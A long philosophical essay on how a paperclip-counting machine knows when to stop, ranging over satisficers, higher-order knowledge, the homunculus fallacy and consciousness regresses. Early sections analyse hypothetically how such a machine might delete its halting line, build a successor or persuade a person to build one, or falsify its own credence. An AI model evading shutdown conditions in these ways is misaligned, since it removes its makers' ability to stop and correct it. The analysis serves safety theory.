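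A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target level could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the remaining work to that maximiser. If it can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simplest way to succeed.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser gets an agent at least as much utility as not becoming one. But a satisficer doesn't care about getting more utility than it needs, so the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for an agent that can reach its threshold without becoming a maximiser. Such an agent is indifferent between becoming a maximiser and any other good-enough plan. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. A reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggested choosing at random among the good-enough actions, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing, but admitted that an agent below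 its threshold would still have a reason to turn itself into an optimiser.

A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, who is content with an expected nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn them down for ten, so she can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

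This assumes that Sally judges each choice only when she comes to it. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she could decide to turn down the nine without rewriting herself. Armstrong concluded from this that a satisficer who plans this way already behaves like a maximiser. That is true on the game show, where only one strategy is good enough. If several strategies were good enough, she could still choose among them by her original rule.

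Other readers objected that a satisficer is better understood as an agent that gets no extra utility from anything beyond its target. Suppose an agent wants nine paperclips and is offered a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer. An agent that doesn't value paperclips after the ninth would reject the offer and take nine certain ones. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself on the game show, since ten paperclips are worth no more to it than nine. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser with limited utility. He was right, and limited utility doesn't make an agent stop, since Bostrom's machine needed only 32 paperclips and kept testing them.

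Requiring the agent to stay above its level creates a different problem. Armstrong pointed out in the discussion that an agent that must never let its expected utility fall could blind itself or turn itself off, because its expected utility can't fall without new information. After one clean count, a second count has about a 1.1% chance of lowering the paperclip machine's credence back to 0.9, so a machine that had to stay above 0.99 would do better to cover the lens than to count again.

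### Would a halting condition survive?

A halting condition isn't part of the machine's utility function, so the machine may treat it as an obstacle. One reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* thought that the line "if P(G) > p then terminate" would work in an agent that couldn't improve itself and didn't know the line was there. An agent that knew about the line but couldn't remove it might look for a way around it. An agent that could rewrite itself would probably delete the line if it understood that maximising expected utility was the best way to achieve its goals.

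Hibbard proved that an agent maximising expected utility won't change its utility function, because it judges every possible change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that nothing else can read or alter the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only for a definite improvement. Under these assumptions, a machine with the threshold in its utility function would keep it there, though it might still falsify its credence. The proof doesn't cover a separate line of code that switches the machine off.

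The machine has a reason to delete the line only if it could gain something by working longer. In the earlier example of testing with repairs, the first two tests were worth 0.0085 and 0.0004 after penalties. If the line would stop the machine before it ran either test, deleting the line is worth 0.0089, and the machine should delete it unless the penalty for doing so is at least that large. But if the threshold is 0.9995, the line stops the machine after two clean tests, when it would have stopped anyway. Deleting the line then gains nothing, so an agent that changes itself only for a definite improvement will leave it alone. The same is true if the machine has no wire and can't make repairs.

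The reader who doubted that the line would survive made an exception for a safeguard that "endorses itself", but thought this would be hard to arrange. The example suggests that the machine's preferences have to give it a reason to stop at about the same point as the line would. The line is then mainly a backup in case the machine makes a mistake.

Even a line that the machine can't delete stops only the machine it belongs to. Before it halts, the machine could build another machine to go on testing the batch. The makers could extend the line to cover every machine that this one builds, but then the machine might persuade a person to build one. Another reader pointed out that extending the line to everything the machine influences would go too far, because the machine influences everybody just by existing.

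### Wanting to be certain of being certain

Suppose the makers leave the threshold in the machine's utility function, and the machine isn't sure it can read its own memory correctly. Its expected utility is then its credence that its credence in G has reached 0.99, which is a higher-order probability. It therefore has a reason to check its memory, and if checking carries no penalty, it may keep checking forever.

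This is the endless testing from Bostrom's footnote, applied to a memory cell instead of a tray. The machine uses its estimate of its own credence to decide what to do, but it wants only for its credence in G to be high enough. However often it checks its memory, it doesn't also come to want certainty about the checks, so there isn't yet an endless series of levels.

The levels of certainty matter again if the makers include them in the machine's goal. Suppose that being certain that its credence has reached 0.99 is worth 0.01 to the machine, being certain of that certainty is worth half as much, and so on. If each level needs a separate check with a penalty of 0.0005, the machine will check five levels and stop, because the sixth is worth only about 0.0003. If every level is worth 0.01, the machine will never stop, because the next level is always worth checking. If the machine instead scores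 nothing until it has every level, no finite number of checks is worth anything, so it has no reason to start.

All this assumes that the machine has to check each level separately. A reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggested programming the machine to treat every inspection of its own state as completely accurate, but doubted that this would last in an agent that could improve itself. While it lasted, the machine would gain all the levels at once when it read a credence of 0.99 in its memory, even if it had written the 0.99 there itself and there were only 31 paperclips on the tray.

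## Is the demand to know that one knows a homunculus mistake?

For a machine to be certain of its own certainty, some part of it must inspect the number in its memory. One reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* thought that requiring this inspection repeats an old mistake. In this reader's view, asking for more than "merely" storing a number, such as knowing that one knows, is like explaining sight by putting a homunculus inside the head to do the looking. A homunculus is an imagined inner agent that has the ability it was meant to explain.

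The reader was probably Charlie Steiner, who posted as Manfred, has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes about how machines might learn human values. The post's author singled Manfred out as having got the point, and another reader, after going through the comments, wrote "Manfred: Elegantly put".

### A viewer behind the eyes

LessWrong's reference entry *Homunculus Fallacy* illustrates the mistake with an account of vision in which the retina records an image, the optic nerve carries it to the visual cortex, and the visual cortex sends it to the rest of the brain, which "sees" it. The first steps are roughly right, but the last one uses "sees", the word that needed explaining. Anyone who stops there is in effect imagining a little person in the head who watches a screen.

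We can then ask how the little person sees. If he has a retina, a nerve and a visual cortex, he needs a still smaller person inside him, and so on without end. If he sees without an inner viewer, then however he does so is the real explanation of vision, and we could have applied it to the whole person in the first place.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny, who named the homunculus fallacy in 1971, diagnosed it differently. He started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see, hear or be conscious. Kenny thought the fallacy was to apply such words recklessly to things that aren't enough like people, including brains and electrical systems. He considered this habit dangerous because it can lead to confusion about both concepts and methods, though scientists often defend it as a harmless teaching aid.

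These two diagnoses are distinct, because a human word can be misapplied without causing a regress. An engineer who says that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees is using a human word for an unsuitable object, but no regress follows, because she can also describe the metal strip that bends and opens the switch. Kenny's diagnosis also gives no special reason to object to *levels* of knowledge. If the paperclip machine is too unlike a person to know that it knows how many paperclips there are, it is probably too unlike a person to know the number at all. Steiner's comparison therefore depends on the regress.

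### The cook who never salts the soup

Stopping is something an agent does, unlike vision, which happens to it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle found a parallel regress in action. He was attacking the view that an act is intelligent because the agent first considered a rule for doing it.

Suppose a cook salts her soup intelligently because she first considers the rule "add salt late". She could consider rules badly, by thinking of a rule for bread instead or by thinking of the right one after the soup has been served. Her considering therefore has to be intelligent too, and on the view under attack this means that she must first have considered, intelligently, how to consider. The same requirement applies to that earlier considering, and so on without end, so she can never begin.

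Ryle concluded that the intelligence lies in how the cook salts the soup, tasting and adjusting as she goes, and not in an earlier act. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, he rejected the "ghostly process" of consulting inner rules but didn't want to ban talk about minds, as a strict behaviourist would. His argument therefore allows an agent to have rules, beliefs and stored numbers. It rejects only the requirement that the agent consult a rule before every intelligent act.

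Some later philosophers think that knowing how to do something consists in knowing truths. They reply that a truth can guide the cook without her stopping to consider it. That reply seems right, but it gives up the premise that Ryle attacked. The machine's halting condition guides it in this way, since no part of the machine first considers whether the condition applies. If the makers added a part to approve every step before the machine took it, that part would have steps of its own, and something would have to approve those.

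### Homunculi that get simpler

Programmers often talk about inner agents, and their programs work. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes his defence of this habit from his 1978 book *Brainstorms*. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. These are homunculi, but each does only part of the job. The programmer then divides each of them into smaller and less clever ones, until those at the bottom only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. A simple mechanism can do that, so no further homunculi are needed.

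The halting condition only picks the larger of two numbers, the machine's credence and 0.99. This requires no intelligence, so the condition is already at the bottom of Dennett's hierarchy. Requiring the machine to also *know* that its credence has reached 0.99 before it can halt would give this job to a part that needs some intelligence.

Dennett's defence can't justify that demand, because each level of knowledge is more sophisticated than the last. Carrie Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* sets out the usual conditions on acceptable homunculi. Each must do something different from the whole and simpler than it, and the division must continue until the parts have no intelligence. But knowing that one knows is no simpler than knowing, since it also seems to require some idea of what knowledge is. If the machine needed each level in order to act on the one below, it would depend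 on increasingly intelligent parts.

In 2008 Dennett still thought his account was basically right, but he regretted calling the team of homunculi a "committee" because the word suggested an orderly bureaucracy, like a computer in which every circuit gets all the power it needs. He had come to think that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. He concluded that he had stopped the series "at least one step too early". The change matters a good deal for a theory of the brain, but the series still ends.

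Figdor herself rejects the conditions. She points out that scientists often explain what a whole does by saying that its parts do the same thing. A machine lifts boxes because its engine has a camshaft that lifts valves, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Psychology has similar cases. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of how a system learns to predict what will happen next, and they meant it to apply to groups of neurons as well as whole animals. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate the activity of real neurons.

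Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that such talk about neurons is nonsense, because the meaning of words like "predict" prevents us from applying them to parts of an animal. Dennett answered that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the abilities. Figdor finds this too convenient, because it lets defenders of simpler homunculi dismiss any evidence that a part really does predict or remember. She thinks an ability stops being mysterious when it is familiar and we have an objective way to tell when something has it. Equations give us such a way for rotation, whether the thing rotating is a planet, a ballerina or an atomic nucleus, and psychologists now have equations for some mental abilities, such as choosing between two options.

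Her examples show that an explanation can repeat an ability without being empty. But an engineer can explain how a camshaft lifts a valve by the shape of the cam and the turning of the shaft, without supposing that there is a smaller camshaft inside it. The inner viewer, by contrast, is supposed to exist because an image is no use until somebody sees it. That reason applies again to the image inside the viewer's own head, and having to use it at every stage causes the regress.

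### Seeing what one doesn't believe

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, argued in *The Homunculus Problem* (2021) that the idea of a little person in the head is partly right. He used a well-known illusion in which a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequered board. A dark square outside the shadow looks much darker than a light square inside it, although the two are the same shade of grey.

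A common explanation is that the brain adjusts the colours for the shadow, and "we" see the adjusted version. Demski objected that this again involves a picture in the head and someone who looks at it. He also thought it didn't fit what people see, because a full adjustment would remove the shadow and they still see it. When a reader suggested that the inner picture might contain a fainter shadow, he granted that this would fit the obvious things people say about the brightness of the squares, but suspected that no single picture could fit the whole experience.

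The homunculus story is right that people can disbelieve their own eyes. Once someone has shown you that the patches match, you believe it, but one still looks darker. You are much like a little person watching a screen they don't trust. A simple Bayesian reasoner can't be in this position, because it has only its credence that the first patch is darker. If that credence is high, the illusion has fooled it. If it is low, the reasoner has no illusion, and if it is 0.5, the reasoner is merely unsure. Demski concluded that rejecting the homunculus isn't enough and that we need a better way to talk about experience, which he didn't claim to have.

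The paperclip machine could, in a thin sense, see a bent paperclip and believe that it is straight, without containing a viewer. Suppose that a flaw in the lens makes every wire at the left edge of the tray look bent. The image recogniser reports a probability of 0.95 that paperclip 7, which lies there, is bent, and it will report this however often the machine looks. Another part stores a record of the flaw and the fact that 2% of the machine's paperclips come out bent. Since straight paperclips look just as bent at that edge, this part keeps its credence at 0.02.

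Some of Demski's readers gave roughly this answer, proposing that different parts of the mind have different information. It shows that an agent can have one part that reports and another that assesses the reports without starting a regress, though it doesn't explain what an illusion feels like. It also shows that a single stored number is sometimes not enough. If the machine relied on the 0.95 alone, it would throw away a good paperclip, so it also needs a record about its own eyesight.

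Demski preferred to say that there really is a falling glass and that you really observe it, though not in every detail and not infallibly, because no stage of perception is the one where observing finally happens. People with some scientific training often claim that you never see the glass, only the light that reaches your eyes. But the eye compresses what it receives before sending it on, so one could equally claim that you observe only signals in the visual cortex, and the next stage of the brain receives those imperfectly too.

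*A Little Puzzle about Termination* similarly retreats from the paperclips to the machine's credence about them, and then to its credence about that credence. Following Demski, we could say that the machine's goal is about the paperclips and that it uses its credence, however fallible, to keep track of them. It doesn't need an inner state that it can't be wrong about before it can act.

### How far the comparison goes

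The puzzle's argument depends on the premise that the machine can't act on its credence until it knows what its credence is. But this knowledge would be another state of the machine. If the machine can't use a state until it knows that it is in it, it can't use this knowledge until it knows that it has it, and so on. The premise that an image is no use until somebody sees it has the same fault, and the same answer applies to both. If the machine can act directly on any state in the series, it might as well act on the first.

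So the homunculus comparison works against the puzzle's argument, but not against every demand to know that one knows. A homunculus is a failed explanation, whereas a second level of knowledge isn't meant to explain the first. The woman who walked straight to her parked car found it because she knew where it was. She also came to know that she knew, and this further fact might explain why she told her friend not to worry.

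Levels of knowledge can also stop at some point without undermining the lower levels. In good light, the machine in the lamp example had two levels of knowledge that there were 32 paperclips but no third, and it still had the first two. A series of homunculi can't stop in this way. If each one can see only by means of the next, the last one sees nothing, so the others see nothing either.

The homunculus comparison also doesn't answer Goldstein, whose rule for the driver concerns only what she is allowed to do and does not assume a second driver inside her. Anyone who thinks the rule is excessive needs a different kind of objection, such as Salow's.

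In the discussion under the puzzle, a reader also acknowledged that people examine their own thinking at several levels, and that programmers could presumably make a machine that does so too. Writers on AI often assume this, for instance when they ask whether an AI would suspect that it was inside a simulation. The post's author agreed, and explained that the puzzle was only about confusing the levels with one another. Another reader wondered how to calculate the level of self-knowledge that a given task needs.

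### A counter and its checker

We can start that calculation for a simple enough machine. Suppose the paperclips drop past a counter with a numbered wheel, and the machine halts when the wheel shows 32. In one batch in 100, the wheel fails to return to zero after the previous batch. It still shows 32, so the machine halts at once over an empty tray. The makers consider adding a checker.

| Checker | What it does | Empty trays per million batches |
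|---|---|---|
| None | | 10,000 |
| Reader | Reads the wheel and confirms that it shows 32 | 10,000 |
| Coin-flipper | Flips a coin, then halves the machine's recorded doubt whatever the result | 10,000 |
| Watcher | Resets the wheel if it hasn't moved since the last batch, but is itself broken 1% of the time | 100 |
| Watcher with a tester | As above, with a device that finds and repairs 99% of broken watchers | 1 |

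The reader is this machine's homunculus. It approves whenever the wheel shows 32, which is exactly when the machine would have halted without it. Anyone who doubts the wheel has the same reason to doubt the reader's approval, and adding a second reader to confirm the first would not help.

The coin-flipper comes from a commenter on the puzzle, who observed that such a checker might never stop. The flips also make the machine more confident for no reason, which is worse than repeating the question. If the recorded doubt starts at 0.01, ten flips reduce it to about 0.00001, but one tray in 100 is still empty.

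The watcher is useful because it responds to something the number on the wheel doesn't show, and because it can correct the fault. It is also much simpler than the counter. It can't count and has no information about how many paperclips the customer ordered, and a lever that the wheel knocks aside as it turns could detect the movement. A monitor therefore doesn't need the ability it monitors, whereas an inner viewer would.

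The makers could add a tester for the tester, and so on, but each new device matters only when everything below it has failed. If the devices fail independently, the watcher matters in one batch in 100, its tester in one in 10,000, and a tester for the tester in one in a million. If they share a power cable, one fault could disable them all. The series has no natural end, but the makers can stop wherever the next device isn't worth its price, and the devices already installed will work without it.

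It is less clear that the watcher gives the machine any knowledge about its own knowledge. The reader who described the coin-flipper also imagined asking a helper to check that some books are in order, without saying they would soon go on a library shelf. The helper has checked their order, but it sounds wrong to say that the helper has checked that they are ready for the shelf. The reader thought the same about a script that multiplies prime factors together to see whether they give the original number. The programmer is checking the factorisation, using a script that has no information about what the multiplication is for.

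By that standard, the watcher checks only that a wheel has moved, and only the makers, who know why this matters, check the count. To check its own count, the machine would have to represent the counter as something that could miscount the paperclips. The machine with the flawed lens did a little of this when it disregarded its own report on paperclip 7.

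## Does being aware of one's own mind require an endless series of mental states?

A lever can detect a jammed wheel without being aware of anything, but people are often aware of what their own minds are doing. A woman who hears a kettle whistle usually knows both that it is whistling and that she is hearing it. Philosophers have worried since antiquity that even this self-awareness would require an endless series of mental states.

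The worry comes from a natural view about what makes a mental state conscious. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong described a lorry driver who suddenly realises that he has driven for miles without being aware of it. He must have seen the bends, because he steered round them, but he wasn't aware of seeing them. That seems to be why his seeing wasn't conscious. The regress needs three premises:

1. A mental state is conscious only if one is aware of it.
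2. Being aware of a mental state is a separate mental state.
3. This awareness must itself be conscious.

The third premise is plausible because someone who has no idea that she is aware of something hardly seems to be aware of it. But if all three premises are true, the woman's hearing is conscious only if she is in a second conscious state, which requires a third, and so on. A mind that can have only finitely many states could never have a conscious one. Even if a mind could have infinitely many, the premises wouldn't explain why any of them is conscious. As with the goal that mentions itself, the premises could be true if every state in the series were conscious, but also if none were.

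### Seeing that one sees

Around 350 BC, Aristotle asked in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*) whether we are aware that we see through sight itself or through another sense. If it is through another sense, we need a further sense to be aware of that one, and so on. To avoid an infinite regress, he argued, "we must somewhere assume a sense which is aware of itself", and we may as well assume that this sense is sight.

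Caston (2002) points out in *Aristotle on Consciousness* that this argument needs the extra premise that we perceive every one of our perceptions, since otherwise the series could stop. Aristotle did believe this, and he used it against earlier thinkers who held that the eye is made of fire because people see a flash when they rub their eyes in the dark. He objected that a fiery eye would see itself all the time, and since nobody can see something without being aware of seeing it, we would constantly notice the fire, which we don't. Armstrong's driver looks like a counterexample to Aristotle's premise.

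Translators usually take the argument to be about senses, but the Greek word can also mean an act of perceiving, and Caston prefers that reading. It makes the conclusion stronger, because even without an extra sense, sight might still produce an act of seeing, a second act of perceiving the first, a third act of perceiving the second, and so on. On Caston's reading, the act of seeing is already an awareness of itself, so the series never starts.

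Aristotle saw a difficulty with the idea that we perceive our seeing by sight. We perceive colour by sight, so our seeing ought to have a colour. He replied that we use sight for more than seeing colours, since we also use it to tell when it is dark, and that the eye does in a way take on the colour of what it sees.

### One act with two objects

The German philosopher Franz Brentano defended a similar view in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). In 1867 he had thought that people perceive their own perceptions with a special inner sense, but he now held that hearing a tone and being aware of hearing it "form one single mental phenomenon", which has two objects, the tone and itself. This view contradicts the second premise, that awareness of a state is a separate state.

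Textor argues in *Brentano on Consciousness* that Brentano adopted this view for a reason other than stopping the regress. Brentano did expect the regress to trouble his readers. They would start to doubt that every mental act is conscious when they learned that this seemed to require several layers of awareness, "like three boxes, one inside the other". But they could avoid the regress by accepting that some mental acts are unconscious. According to *Husserl's reception of Brentano's inner consciousness*, Brentano thought this possibility was worth examining precisely because it seemed able to avert the regress.

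His main argument needs only the assumption that people are sometimes aware of what they hear:

1. Suppose that hearing a tone and being aware of hearing it are separate acts.
2. Someone who is aware of hearing a tone is thereby also aware of the tone.
3. The tone would then be present to her twice, once in each act.
4. But it is present only once, so there is only one act.

The second step is the weakest. Brentano found it evident, but Textor notes his opponents' view that being aware of a mental act gives access only to the act, not to its object. They could compare the awareness to a caption, which can mention the colours in a painting without being a second painting.

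Language offers a parallel to a single mental act with two objects. Fréchette (2018), reviewing Textor's book *Brentano's Mind*, describes its example of someone who says "We will be late". The speaker uses one word, "we", to refer to several people, including herself. A sentence can also be about itself without a second sentence, as "This sentence has five words" is.

Critics writing in German have long objected that the regress comes back in a new form. If the woman's hearing is an awareness of itself, she must also be aware that it is an awareness of itself, then aware of that, and so on. Textor answers, as Fréchette reports it, that she is aware of the whole act, of which her awareness is only a part. The regress would return only if she also had to be aware of her awareness in particular. This seems right, since the sentence with five words can be about itself without stating that it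 is. Fréchette is less sure that Brentano thought awareness was directed at hearing the way hearing is directed at a tone. Awareness and hearing might only be correlated, as poverty and crime are, without one being about the other.

Later philosophers such as Uriah Kriegel have developed Brentano's idea into self-representational theories, which hold that a state is conscious because it represents itself in the right way. An obvious objection is that the sentence "This sentence has five words" represents itself but isn't conscious. Kriegel replies that a sentence has meaning only because people use it to mean something, whereas a conscious state doesn't get its meaning from an interpreter. This reply excludes the sentence but leaves much unexplained about how a brain state can represent itself at all.

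The paperclip machine also avoided an endless series of states. In Moses's sense of "know", a single state of its memory gave it every level of knowledge that there were 32 good paperclips. But that state didn't have to represent itself. If the machine's makers copied Brentano more literally and wrote a test that ran itself, they might get something like the program `done()`, which never returns a result when the paperclips are good.

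### A last state that nobody is aware of

David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory denies the third premise instead. When the woman consciously hears the kettle, she has a second mental state, a thought that she is hearing it. This thought makes her hearing conscious, but usually isn't conscious itself. If she turns her attention inwards, she may have a third state, a thought about the second, which makes the second conscious too. The series can be short because its last state is always unconscious.

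Rosenthal argues that a thought can make another mental state conscious without being conscious itself, because it doesn't have to pass on a property of its own. Being conscious is more like being watched, and a guard can watch a prisoner without being watched himself.

This reply leads to another objection. If thinking about something can make it conscious, a stone should become conscious when somebody thinks about it. Defenders of the theory answer that it explains only what makes mental states conscious, and a stone isn't a mental state. The answer is fair, but it doesn't explain why being thought about should make a mental state conscious and not a stone.

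Caston lists further problems with the theory. Conscious states seem to be conscious in themselves, not because something observes them from outside. The theory also requires many more mental states than people would otherwise suppose they had, and it rules out the possibility that every mental state is conscious. A thought about hearing might also occur when there is no hearing. Rosenthal accepts that the woman would then seem to herself to hear a kettle. Critics find this puzzling because the theory was meant to explain what makes her hearing conscious, and here there is no hearing to explain.

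A halting condition is a last step of the same kind. It checks the machine's credence, and no other part of the machine has to check the halting condition. Anyone can confirm that the halting condition works by seeing the machine stop. But Rosenthal's critics dispute whether an unconscious thought is enough to make someone's hearing conscious, and no equally simple test shows whether it is.

### Awareness of the world alone

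One can also reject the first premise, that a state is conscious only if one is aware of it. Fred Dretske argued that a conscious state makes a person aware of something, usually something in the world, and that the person needn't be aware of the state. Suppose you look at two large patterns of spots, identical except for an extra spot in one. You see every spot in both but don't notice any difference. Your experiences of the two patterns both seem to be conscious, and they differ because one includes the extra spot, but you aren't aware that they differ.

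The lorry driver is a problem for this view, because he was presumably aware of the road and still seemed to lack something. Dretske could say that the driver saw the road consciously and lacked only awareness of his own seeing. This won't satisfy someone who shares the intuition that the driver was "on autopilot", but that intuition may have more to do with his inability to recall the bends than with what he experienced at the time. People often forget things they were fully conscious of.

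The makers of the paperclip machine also fixed it by dropping a requirement. The machine needs a credence of 0.99 but doesn't need to know that it has one. The makers were free to drop that requirement because they decided when the machine should stop. Dretske can't decide what consciousness is, so he has to show that the premise is false. A machine that stops at the right time wouldn't be evidence for his view or for its rivals, because it might stop without being conscious of anything.

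### Recognising oneself

The woman by the kettle is aware that she is the one hearing it. Many philosophers have explained this by reflection, in which a person turns her attention from the world to herself. According to Dieter Henrich's 1966 reconstruction, the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte saw in the 1790s that this explanation is circular.

Henrich sets out two difficulties for the idea that self-awareness comes from reflection. First, if the person reflecting is already self-aware, reflection can't be the source of her self-awareness, and if she isn't, there is no self-aware person for her reflection to find. Second, she must recognise what she finds as herself, which requires some earlier acquaintance with herself. If that acquaintance also came from reflection, it would require a still earlier one, and so on. Fichte concluded that self-awareness must be there from the start,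 in a form in which the knower and the known are not separate.

One reply is that this names the phenomenon without explaining it. Ernst Tugendhat objected that Henrich had created the difficulty himself by treating self-awareness as a relation between a subject and an object that turn out to be the same. For Tugendhat, being aware of oneself means knowing *that* one is in pain, say, or *that* one hears a kettle, which doesn't involve finding and recognising an inner object. Henrich's defenders can still ask how a person knows that she is the one who hears the kettle.

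Sydney Shoemaker gave a related argument about self-reference in 1968. You might see someone with an untied shoelace on a shop's security screen and realise that it is you because they wave when you do. This works only if you already know that *you* are waving. Perhaps you learned that by recognising your red coat on another screen, but then you had to know that you were wearing a red coat. If all your knowledge about yourself depended on identifying somebody as yourself, you would need an endless series of identifications. So you must know some things about yourself without having identified anyone, as when you feel your arm go up.

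Shoemaker's conclusion is more modest than Fichte's because it doesn't require a special acquaintance with a self. A machine can satisfy a simple version of it. Suppose ten numbered paperclip machines display their credences on a wall panel, and each may stop when its own credence reaches 0.99. A machine that reads the panel has to identify its own line. It could look for the number 7, but only if it can determine that it is number 7 without consulting another panel. A machine connected directly to its own memory doesn't have to pick its credence out from the others. This explains how a machine can use information about itself, but not how it could be aware of itself as Fichte thought people are.

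### Spinoza's two claims

Baruch Spinoza dealt with a similar regress in the *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1677. Finding the truth seems to require a good method, finding that method seems to require another, and so on without end. Spinoza compared this to an argument that nobody can forge iron, because forging takes a hammer, and making a hammer takes another hammer and other tools. People actually began with simple things that they could make with what nature had given them, and used these to make better ones. He thought the mind similarly starts with some true ideas and uses them to find more. A person has to know something before they can know that they know it, so knowing it can't depend on first knowing that they know it.

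In the *Ethics*, also published in 1677, Spinoza claimed that whoever knows something thereby knows that they know it, knows that they know that, and so on to infinity. This version of the KK principle is compatible with the *Treatise*, which denies that the higher levels come before the knowledge, because the *Ethics* says that they come along with it. If both are right, the series is infinite, but nobody has to complete it before knowing something.

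Spinoza thought that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, because he held that an idea and the idea of that idea are the same thing. Brentano later made a similar claim, that hearing and the awareness of hearing are one act. The obvious objection is that people know things without realising it, like the examinee who had forgotten her history lessons. Spinoza could reply that his claim concerns only true ideas in a demanding sense, which leave no room for doubt. He regarded ordinary sense experience as a source of error, so he wouldn't have counted a number read from a camera as knowledge of this kind. Like Hintikka's strong kind of knowledge, his claim is therefore of little help to the paperclip machine.

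### Does rationality require true beliefs about one's own beliefs?

Even if people can know something without knowing that they know it, they might be irrational when they don't know what they *believe*. Barnett's *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* distinguishes three things that rationality might require of someone who believes it will rain.

| Possible requirement | Does it lead to an endless series? |
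|---|---|
| She knows that she believes it | Yes |
| She believes that she believes it | Yes |
| She doesn't believe that she *doesn't* believe it | No |

If a person must have a belief about each of her beliefs, she needs infinitely many, because each new belief is a belief too. Alex Byrne and Quassim Cassam, among others, object that this is too much to ask. Barnett rejects all three requirements but doesn't think this objection settles the matter. Many philosophers accept that a rational person believes whatever follows from her beliefs, which also requires infinitely many beliefs. For example, someone who believes there are 32 paperclips would have to believe there are fewer than 33, fewer than 34, and so on. Those philosophers either treat the requirement as an ideal or restrict it to claims the person has considered. Defenders of self-knowledge requirements could do the same, or they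 could defend only the third requirement, which a person can meet by having no opinion about her own beliefs.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will", although both halves could be true. If it is also irrational to *believe* this, then a rational person who believes that it will rain apparently can't also believe that she doesn't. The usual explanation is that believing the whole claim makes it false, because anyone who believes it also believes its first half, which contradicts the second.

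Barnett replies that a belief can be bound to be false without being irrational. Suppose a doctor tells a patient who knows nothing about the brain that her cortex has stopped working, and she believes it. If having beliefs requires a working cortex, her belief must be false, but she isn't irrational to trust her doctor.

A defender could say that the patient, unlike someone who believes Moore's sentence, couldn't have foreseen her mistake. Barnett therefore gives an example in which the mistake is foreseeable. An oracle that has always been right tells Sylvie that she won't now come to believe any new claim of the form "A and B". She has excellent reason to believe both that the oracle predicted this and that the prediction is true. But if she combines the two into one belief, she makes the prediction false. Barnett thinks she should believe the combined claim anyway, at least until she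 notices that she has done so, because her evidence supports it.

This is hard to accept, and Barnett admits that the case is tricky. But the alternatives don't help his opponents much. If they say that Sylvie may believe both halves without combining them, then someone could also believe that it will rain, believe that she doesn't believe it, and avoid Moore's absurd sentence by never combining the two. If they say instead that Sylvie faces conflicting requirements, then the person with the mistaken belief about herself might also face conflicting requirements.

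Shoemaker argued the opposite, that nobody could be fully rational and yet *self-blind*, meaning unable to learn about their own beliefs except as other people do, by observing what they say and do. The paperclip machine might be self-blind in this sense, able to find out about its beliefs only from an activity log. Suppose it believes that there are 32 good paperclips, but the log wrongly shows that it has no beliefs about the tray. The machine then also believes that it doesn't believe there are 32. Barnett's view allows the machine to be perfectly rational despite this mistake about itself, while Shoemaker's implies that its reasoning is defective as well as its log.
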